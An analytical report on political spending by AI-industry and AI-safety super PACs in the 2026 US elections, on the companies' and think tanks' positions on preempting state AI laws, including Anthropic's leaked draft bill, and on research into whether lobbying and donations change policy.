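Reports of how much AI groups spent on the New York House District 12 primary range from $21 million to $27 million, mainly because journalists counted different groups on different dates. Almost everyone agrees with the figure in Transformer's *Think Big* of $8.16 million spent against Bores, but reports differ on how much was spent for him. Besides Public First, the groups supporting him included You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which had spent $1.9 million by early June, and Dream NYC, which had spent about $580,000, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*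 put the total for Bores at more than $18 million, of which roughly $12 million came from Public First.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $8.16 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Transformer |
| $13.2 million | Public First, for Bores, as of October | Tech Influence Watch |
| $15.03 million | Public First, for Bores, as of December | Transformer |
| $19 million | All AI safety groups, for Bores | Rogelberg |
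| $21.3 million | Both networks together, as of October | Sledge |
| $27 million | All AI groups on both sides | Rogelberg |
| Over $40 million | All outside money, including groups unconnected with AI | Sataua |

Most of the figures are consistent. Sledge's $21.3 million is the $8.16 million spent against Bores plus the $13.2 million that Tech Influence Watch counted for Public First. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes the other safety groups. The main puzzle is why Public First's total rose by $1.8 million between October and December, months after the primary. The most likely reason is late or corrected filings. Committees can amend their reports, and Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker replaces old versions with new ones.

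It is harder to tell whether Leading the Future's $8 million caused Bores's defeat. He lost by only a few thousand votes, so the attack ads could have decided the race even if their effect was modest. But Lasher was the favourite and had other advantages, including $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. The groups supporting Bores also outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

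The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In November 2025, Weigel wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had not been near the front of the field, and that becoming the industry's first enemy gave his campaign a boost. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that by March a poll put Bores at 20 per cent, one point ahead of Lasher. By then, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attack ads, and the Bores allies mentioned in the article had spent about $600,000. Bores therefore gained ground while his attackers were outspending his allies, which is consistent with a backlash.

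The poll is weak evidence of a backlash, because Public First Action supplied it and had an interest in showing Bores gaining. Candidates in a crowded race also become better known as election day approaches, whether or not they are attacked. Still, an estimate of Leading the Future's effect should include the reaction it provoked as well as the effect of its ads. The attack brought Bores national attention and probably much of Public First's $15 million, so it is unclear whether the campaign lost him any votes overall.

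Even if the ads decided the race, Leading the Future gained little. Lasher, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and told the AI companies in the victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

### The general election

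After June the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

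Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The unspent money supports this explanation, since Leading the Future could have afforded to do more. But focusing on primaries would make sense even for a popular industry. Fewer people vote in them, so each dollar reaches a larger share of the electorate, and in a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

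The AI super PACs' largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. Tech Influence Watch later put the total at $5.2 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, made the money a campaign issue, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. Voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, so the link with data centres probably didn't help Graham, but one race isn't enough to show whether it changed the result.

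The table below gives results from seven of the closer races where either network spent money. Some of the money went to the candidates' primaries.

| Race | Network and position | Amount | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
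| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $310,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |
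| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $599,000 | Won |

In these races, Leading the Future spent about $5.9 million on losers and $310,000 on a winner. Public First spent about $1.8 million on losers and $870,000 on the winning side. Public First's record looks better only because the table leaves out the $15 million it spent for Bores, more than half of its spending on federal candidates.

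Party explains these results better than AI money does. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress. The Republican lost in six of the seven races, regardless of which network had backed a candidate. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans, and its one winner was a Democrat. In Florida, the only race in the table where both networks spent, Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost three to one and its candidate lost. The results might well have been the same if neither network had spent anything.

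### Separating AI money from crypto money

The most widely quoted assessment of the midterms counts crypto and AI super PACs together. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that these PACs had been on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

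Nearly all of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto groups. White's amounts for the nine lost races add up to about $69 million from crypto groups, including $64 million against Brown in Ohio, and about $7 million from AI groups, or roughly a tenth of the headline figure. (The sum is slightly more than White's own total, probably because some amounts include primaries.)

The $7 million came from more than one side of the AI dispute. Leading the Future spent $4.1 million, all in South Carolina, and Public First spent $960,000 in Alabama. The remaining $2 million or so came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. White counts the North Carolina race as mixed because AI money was on both sides. Leading the Future supported Buckhout in the primary, and then Guardrails Alliance,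 which is backed by tech workers and wants strong AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election.

In some races, the influence of the AI and crypto industries cannot be separated. Both spent money in 32 races, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. American Mission and Fairshake's Republican committee both spent in 15 of them and supported the same candidate every time. If one of those candidates won narrowly and later voted against an AI bill, either industry could claim credit.

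### How each side explained the results

Leading the Future said very little about its victory over Bores in New York. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto did not celebrate the result, but told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the network would keep supporting candidates who want national AI rules "with strong and smart guardrails". In July, after the primary, its spokesman Jesse Hunt described its aim as "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, the many safe winners it backed count as successes, because they give it allies in Congress.

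Public First called the primary a "tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory". Carson argued that the race showed how much money the AI safety movement could raise, and that pressure from Public First had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Kovacevich told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". After the general election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That description fits South Carolina, but several of Public First's candidates lost on the same night.

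Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. His remark carries more weight than Public First's verdict because OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But Altman also had a reason to say it, because the network had become unpopular and OpenAI was trying to distance itself from it.

### Does the threat work when the candidates lose?

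A super PAC can lose elections and still get what it wants if its spending frightens legislators. White told Michigan Public that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the spending was mostly about "sending a message to other candidates". Kovacevich, who disagrees with White about much else, made the same point to Rogelberg. Bores also made it in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), presenting the race as a lesson to every other politician about whether anyone could restrain AI.

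The argument is plausible because a legislator loses little by staying silent. Suppose a member of Congress is considering an AI safety bill that few voters have heard of. Sponsoring it might win a handful of votes, but it might also bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Even a small chance of those ads could lead the member to choose another subject, even if Leading the Future spent nothing. Polling by Blue Rose Research is consistent with this. It ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, although AI had risen more than any other issue.

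Wilkins also offers some direct evidence in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quoting the view that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Other groups have shown that such threats can be serious. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) describes how a Fairshake committee spent nearly $5 million to help unseat Al Green, a long-serving Texas Democrat, and pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million to remove the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie. Neither case was about AI, but a legislator who saw Leading the Future copying Fairshake could reasonably have worried.

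Leading the Future's record makes the threat less convincing. It promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians across the country, but Bores was the only candidate it spent money against in 50 races. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else in that way. Calvin said that Leading the Future had entered the New York race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. Calvin campaigns for the other side, so the remark is partly an attempt to make politicians less afraid of the group.

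Some politicians openly defied the industry and did well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressured him, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign and won a state Senate seat. Lasher took an equally hard line in New York. The threat did not silence these politicians, but it may have silenced others, since journalists rarely hear about those who quietly drop a bill.

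The crypto comparison may also be misleading. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that the crypto industry's political strategy does not work for AI. One likely reason is public opinion. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 per cent of voters said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Candidates can use the AI industry's attacks on them to win sympathy, as Bores and Andrews did. The threat of an attack is therefore strongest when voters pay little attention to AI, but each large attack draws their attention to it.

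Better evidence would come from comparing legislators who had reason to fear super PAC spending with similar ones who did not. Members of Congress who are retiring have no primary to lose. If the threat works, members seeking re-election should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills after Leading the Future attacked Bores in November 2025, while retiring members sponsored about as many as before. The gap should also have narrowed after the attack turned out badly. Researchers could make the same comparison in state legislatures, between members who planned to run for Congress and members who did not. Emails or testimony showing that a legislator dropped a particular bill because of the super PAC would be even stronger evidence. So far, the public evidence is mostly anecdotes and opinions from people on one side or the other.

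Legislators could not have feared the fund before its launch made the news, so the threat also cannot explain the earlier steps of the retreat from regulation. The network's first recorded election spending came one day before Trump signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws. New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act is the clearest case to examine, because Leading the Future began attacking the law's co-author only a month before the governor signed it.

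## What do the companies and the think tanks on each side ask for?

Most AI companies, and the free-market think tanks that agree with them, asked for a single set of federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models and add few new duties. Anthropic and the AI safety groups asked for binding rules on the largest developers. The two sides' positions moved closer in 2026, when Leading the Future began promising guardrails and Anthropic circulated a draft bill that safety advocates attacked as too weak.

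### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The idea of pausing state AI laws came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which proposed a "learning period" in 2024. In April 2025, R Street fellow Adam Thierer (2025) presented the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a month before the committee wrote a moratorium into the budget bill. Thierer would have preferred Congress to override state barriers outright, but he doubted that it could agree on what should replace them, so he proposed a temporary ban on certain new AI rules while existing law stayed in force. His pause would have covered both federal and state rules, but the committee's version applied only to the states.

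The main argument for the pause was the cost of complying with many different laws. Thierer notes that state bills use terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk" inconsistently, and that many define artificial intelligence differently. Legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. OpenAI (2025) counted 781 in its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan and asked for relief from them. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a messaging app that has to work differently in Florida and California.

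Counting bills exaggerates the burden on frontier developers. Most bills fail, and few concern frontier models. Thierer names only four states that had considered bills like SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By October 2026, three states had passed frontier laws: California, New York and Illinois. A developer can usually comply with all three by following the strictest, because safety plans and incident reports written for one state rarely break the law in another.

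But if every developer follows California's law everywhere, Californians in effect choose the rules for Texans, who never voted for them. Thierer called this kind of pressure the "Sacramento Effect" in testimony to Congress. This objection is better than the one about cost because it holds even if compliance is cheap.

Nobody has measured the cost of state AI laws well, as a16z's own staff accept. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on commerce between states is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write in *The Evidence Gap* that judges rarely have systematic data on either. They propose that states publish cost estimates with each AI bill and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. Fourteen months earlier, Perault had written that differing state laws "have the power to cripple Little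 Tech". The costs may still be large, but the officials who accepted this argument in 2025 did so without measurements, so its success doesn't show that the evidence persuaded them.

### Large firms and small ones

"Little Tech" is a16z's name for start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue that companies that have grown large try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for rules that newcomers cannot meet. They also promise to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who do not, whatever their party or other views. The essay appeared in July 2024, 13 months before Leading the Future launched. It announced no super PAC or budget, but it gave politicians some warning of the campaign before the retreat from regulation began.

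The economic reasoning is sound, because some compliance costs are the same for every company. A hypothetical law that costs each developer $1 million a year would take 10 per cent of revenue from a start-up earning $10 million, but 0.01 per cent from a company earning $10 billion. Perault adds that some start-ups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off their main work to change a product for one state.

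This argument applies much better to laws like Colorado's, which cover many ordinary businesses that use AI, than to frontier laws. California's SB 53, the frontier law that Newsom signed in 2025, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will catch smaller firms as the technology that is now at the frontier becomes ordinary. But Ball proposes regulating frontier companies as a whole instead of particular models, and a revenue threshold partly does that.

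In March 2025 OpenAI asked the government to protect it from state rules, although its own Sam Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times over the years" (Fortune, 2025). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) made the same request. These requests do not fit Andreessen and Horowitz's view of large companies, which implies that they would ask for more regulation. On frontier models, two of the largest developers wanted the same thing as the start-ups' investors. Their interests also overlap because a16z owns part of OpenAI.

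### Existing law and early mistakes

Opponents of new AI rules argue that the law already covers most of the harms. Thierer cites laws against deceptive business practices and discrimination, product recall powers, and ordinary lawsuits. Dickinson writes, "Fraud is still fraud," and wants legal change in response to technology to be "rare, modest, and general". Perault would let states enforce their consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and criminal laws against AI companies. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer says states could even pass new laws under a moratorium, as long as the laws did not single out AI.

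This is a good answer for fraud or discrimination, where a victim can sue afterwards, but a weaker one for the disasters that frontier regulation aims to prevent. A company that contributed to a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little. General law also rarely requires a developer to tell the government about a danger before anyone gets hurt.

Ball, who is often counted among the sceptics of regulation, largely agrees. The paper argues that policing harmful uses of AI is not enough, and lists safeguards that only the developer can be mainly responsible for, such as monitoring for misuse and giving the government models to test before release. It proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who volunteer for a stricter standard of care. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over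 their customers' misuse. Ball opposes a single government regulator but supports governing frontier companies.

In its submission, OpenAI asked for "liability protections" for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and complained of uncertainty from "state-based liability regimes". That request is hard to reconcile with relying on existing law, because lawsuits can substitute for regulation only if people are able to sue. Ball's proposal also limits lawsuits, but developers would have to meet a higher standard to earn the protection.

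A related argument is that lawmakers who act early will make mistakes and fail to correct them, because they know too little about a new technology to write good rules and agencies revise rules slowly. Dickinson finds a pattern of wonder, fear and hasty legislation in the history of printing, lifts and comic books. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* adds that AI is a collection of different methods, so a single rule for all of it will be too broad or too narrow.

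Ball gives the example of several early rules that defined frontier models by thresholds chosen before "reasoning" models existed. Developers make reasoning models by giving an already trained model much more training, and many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. This is strong evidence that AI rules go out of date quickly. But the mistake made the rules too weak, so it supports letting officials update rules at least as much as it supports waiting.

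A moratorium can also outlast the reasons for it. Thierer cites two precedents for a learning period. One is a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from imposing certain internet taxes, which Congress made permanent in 2016. The other is a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight and expires in 2028, after 24 years. A ten-year pause on AI laws could last much longer than planned if it followed these precedents.

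The last argument is that delay helps China. OpenAI wrote that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones because states can enforce them more easily against domestic companies. Neither OpenAI nor Thierer estimated how much delay compliance would cause. OpenAI also used competition with China to argue for the right to train models on copyrighted material, which would have saved it money whatever China did. The argument may be correct, but it supports almost any request by an American AI company.

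### The campaigns and their money

In November 2025, Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) arm of Leading the Future, launched a $10 million advertising campaign for a national framework. Tech Influence Watch describes the group's work as issue campaigns and "grassroots" organising that presents the industry's agenda as broadly popular. Build American AI does not disclose its donors, so the public cannot tell who paid for the ads. The Brockmans gave to the network as individuals, and OpenAI itself does not appear among its largest donors, though press reports often call the whole network "backed by OpenAI".

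The American Edge Project argues that regulating American technology companies too tightly would help China. Meta, then called Facebook, gave $4 million and was the only donor in the group's first tax filing. As a non-profit, the group does not have to publish its donors, so Meta's current share of its funding is unknown.

The Abundance Institute, a Utah non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, supported the moratorium and publishes research and commentary against early AI rules. It too can keep its donors private. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault is both a fellow at the Abundance Institute and a16z's head of AI policy. His holding both roles does not show that a16z funds the institute.

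The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that buy AI as well as those that build it. On 30 June 2025, the day before the Senate voted on the moratorium, its policy chief, Neil Bradley (2025), called for a "national learning period". The Chamber gets its money largely from its members but does not publish what each pays, so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from AI companies.

Funding alone does not show that a group was paid to hold its opinions. Google has listed R Street among the organisations it supports, but recent AI money cannot explain Thierer's case against precautionary technology rules, which he made in a 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*, eight years before ChatGPT. Even Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), which is hostile to the moratorium, gives the motives for it as "conservative ideology, cash, and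 China". Money may matter more because it pays for staff, events and submissions to Congress, which give existing opinions a larger audience.

The groups also borrow from one another. Thierer told the House committee that state laws would "cripple Little Tech", a phrase from Perault's article for a16z two months earlier. Perault had pointed to a congressional task force that discussed a moratorium after R Street proposed one. An official who read all these documents might have thought several experts had reached the same conclusion independently, when they were partly repeating each other.

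### Anthropic, the safety groups and their money

Anthropic says it wants light but binding rules for the most powerful systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt and called for a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety practices. In September 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, saying it would prefer a federal law but AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress. It gave a similar reason for funding Public First Action, saying the country needed "flexible regulation that allows us to reap the benefits" of AI (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026).

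Many groups besides Anthropic opposed the moratorium. More than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, signed a letter warning that the moratorium would let companies cause social harm without consequences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. The article favours a much narrower moratorium than the Republicans proposed.

The specialist AI safety groups depend heavily on a few wealthy donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another funder. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against preemption, received most of its money from a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy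 also financed a programme that placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices, which gave its ideas a route to legislators, much as industry money does.

Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants, so this money is easier to trace than Build American AI's, though Public First Action's funding is an exception. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, so stricter rules could in principle raise the value of their shares if the rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

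David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the most serious accusation in October 2025. Responding to an essay on the dangers of AI by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a surge in state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53.

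Some of Sacks's case is plausible. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and tests its models, so a law requiring both costs it little and could cost a less prepared rival more. But SB 53 does not fit Sacks's description, because it exempts most start-ups from its main duties, and the companies it covers, such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, can easily afford to comply. Anthropic's position also worsened its relations with an administration that later acted against its models. None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure, since a company can believe in a rule and also expect to gain from it. Outsiders can judge the rule's effects much more easily than the company's motives.

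### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require independent evaluators to check the largest developers and their models, and to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

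Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

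Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the June draft's main provisions for frontier developers as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification, along with three years of preemption.

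In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) finds Anthropic's version weaker on two main points. The first is that evaluators need no licence and can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft is looser here than Ball's proposal, in which the government would authorise the private bodies.

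The second is the power to block a model. The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft also stops state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin concluded that blocking one would probably become harder than under existing law.

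Hashim also criticises the draft for never letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Dickinson and Ball warn that early rules become outdated. The draft's rules would stay the same until Congress acted again, and states could not fill the gap. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

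The Great American AI Act had itself been controversial. In July, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so many state laws. Three months later, advocates were using its successor to show how weak Anthropic's bill was. Hashim points out that incidents with AI systems over the summer had made stronger laws seem possible, so bills were held to a higher standard.

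Anthropic said that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and that it had promoted the same proposals since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The company was used to criticism for wanting too much regulation, but *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes it as now on the defensive.

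The draft is close to the opposite of the strategy that Sacks described. If Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors, it should have asked for strict licensing and strong federal powers, but it asked for less of both than the bill already before Congress. The draft came four months after Commerce forced two of Anthropic's models out of public use, and it fits better with a company protecting itself from the government. Under its terms, Commerce would probably have needed a judge's approval to block those models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. This is still self-interest, and a weak law written by the company it regulates would be a form of capture.

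The episode also shows that funding alone did not determine the safety groups' views. LawAI and the publisher of Transformer, where Hashim's article appeared, were among the first to attack Anthropic's bill, though both have received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor invested in Anthropic.

### Does the industry have one position?

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reported that the companies already disagreed when the White House asked for comments in early 2025. OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's three-tier system for deciding which countries could buy advanced chips, but add more countries to the top tier. Google said the system put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips for China, while Nvidia wanted to sell more there.

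On state laws about frontier models, however, the main proposals have a good deal in common.

| Proposal | State frontier laws | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| a16z, February 2025 | Override | Federal law on how developers design and build models |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Override | A voluntary partnership with the federal government |
| Google, March 2025 | Override | A national framework focused on security |
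| R Street, April 2025 | Override or pause | Existing law, at least for a time |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Override | Compulsory outside evaluation, with courts able to block models |

Some positions changed over the 20 months these proposals span. In 2025 the Chamber and R Street asked for a pause. By mid-2026, the demand was for a national law. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says Congress can protect people and competition at once, and Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that the group supports candidates who understand "the need for a national regulatory framework". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) calls this demand "remarkably consistent" across the industry's super PACs. Groups that all ask for a framework may still disagree about which rules it should contain, because a framework can have almost none.

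Leading developers support the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that works on shared practices for managing the gravest risks, including chemical and biological ones, so they broadly accept that these risks need managing. They disagree about whether the law should require them to do so, and about whether states may act while Congress does nothing. Anthropic supported SB 53 because no federal law existed, while OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in 2025 without proposing binding federal safety duties in its place.

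The industry agrees that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models, but disagrees on how strictly. Overriding state laws would therefore give nearly all of the large developers what they want, including Anthropic if the federal law were substantial enough. When a rule is weakened but survives, who benefits varies from case to case, so it is too broad to say that "the industry" asked for the change.

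## Does research show that lobbying and political money change policy?

Most studies of American politics find that money has little effect on how legislators vote or on whether a particular bill passes. The evidence that donors get better access to officials is stronger, and lobbying can pay for itself even when its effects are tiny. Most of the data predate super PACs, so they are a poor guide to groups like Leading the Future. The more recent studies of AI policy describe how companies try to influence officials but do not measure whether the companies succeed.

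### Why a small industry can beat the public

George Stigler's claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation rests on an argument about what voters know. His example is quotas on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. An informed public vote would have rejected the quotas, but a country cannot vote on every such policy, so voters choose representatives to decide for them. Few people have the time to study oil quotas, whereas the oil companies knew what the quotas were worth to them. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, there is "little doubt about who wins the competition" between two such groups.

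Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. As the theory predicts, limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation in limits on six-wheel trucks.

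These results show that the rules followed economic interests, but Stigler had no measure of lobbying or political donations. The regulated industry did not get its way, since truckers faced limits that suited railways and farmers. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and its main test is about a contest between industries. A later critic in ProMarket says Stigler "overclaims" by presenting industry control as the general rule.

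The truck example may be a better guide to AI than Stigler's famous sentence, because AI companies face organised opponents with money of their own, such as record labels, and also oppose one another. An industry may therefore lose even if it is small, rich and well informed.

### Money and votes

If political donations buy policy, companies pay very little for it compared with what it is worth to them. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) starts from it. Defence companies and their employees gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the federal government spent $134 billion on defence contracts. An earlier study estimated that the sugar subsidy would have narrowly lost a vote in Congress in 1985 without the sugar industry's donations. If that is right,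 $192,000 in donations bought more than $5 billion in benefits over five years.

Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that such bargains are common, because companies would rush to take them if they were. In 2000, 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the ordinary kind that gives limited sums directly to candidates. PACs could give a candidate $10,000 over a two-year election cycle, but their average donation was $1,700.

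A review of nearly 40 studies of PAC donations and votes in Congress found that in about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect, or members who received more money voted with the donors less often. Even when members who received more money from donors voted with them more often, the donations may not have caused the votes, because groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them.

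To separate the effect of donations from that of members' own beliefs, Ansolabehere and colleagues looked at how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most two points, and replacing a Democrat with a Republican with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, which removes the effect of fixed beliefs, the effect of donations disappeared.

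This is good evidence that ordinary donations rarely change votes, but it does not settle whether the AI industry's political money changes policy. Ansolabehere and colleagues explain most political giving as participation, much like giving to charity. In 2000, about 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 each. In the 1997–98 election cycle, a sample of 94 top executives gave only about 0.05 per cent of their annual pay. Leading the Future raised most of its money from a handful of people who gave tens of millions of dollars, and who have more reason to expect a result than someone who gives $115.

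Studies of donations cannot measure the effect of a super PAC's threat to run attack ads. These studies mainly examine recorded votes, and most AI bills never reach a vote.

### What access buys

Donors may get access to policymakers rather than votes. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in a field experiment published in 2016. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, who had all donated to campaigns. It randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told.

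Because the organisation chose the offices at random, the difference was very likely caused by the donations and not by some other quality of the visitors. No other study described here tests cause so clearly. But the experiment measured who got a meeting, not whether the meeting changed a policy. It supports the view that money helps AI companies to be heard, which matters most when an official is undecided or a draft can still change.

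Lobbyists, however, spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists usually work by giving these allies information, political advice and labour, rather than by changing minds. A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft amendments, find supporters and negotiate, but has few staff and cares about many other subjects. When a lobbyist does some of this work, it becomes easier for the legislator to take up the issue and do more for the cause without changing position.

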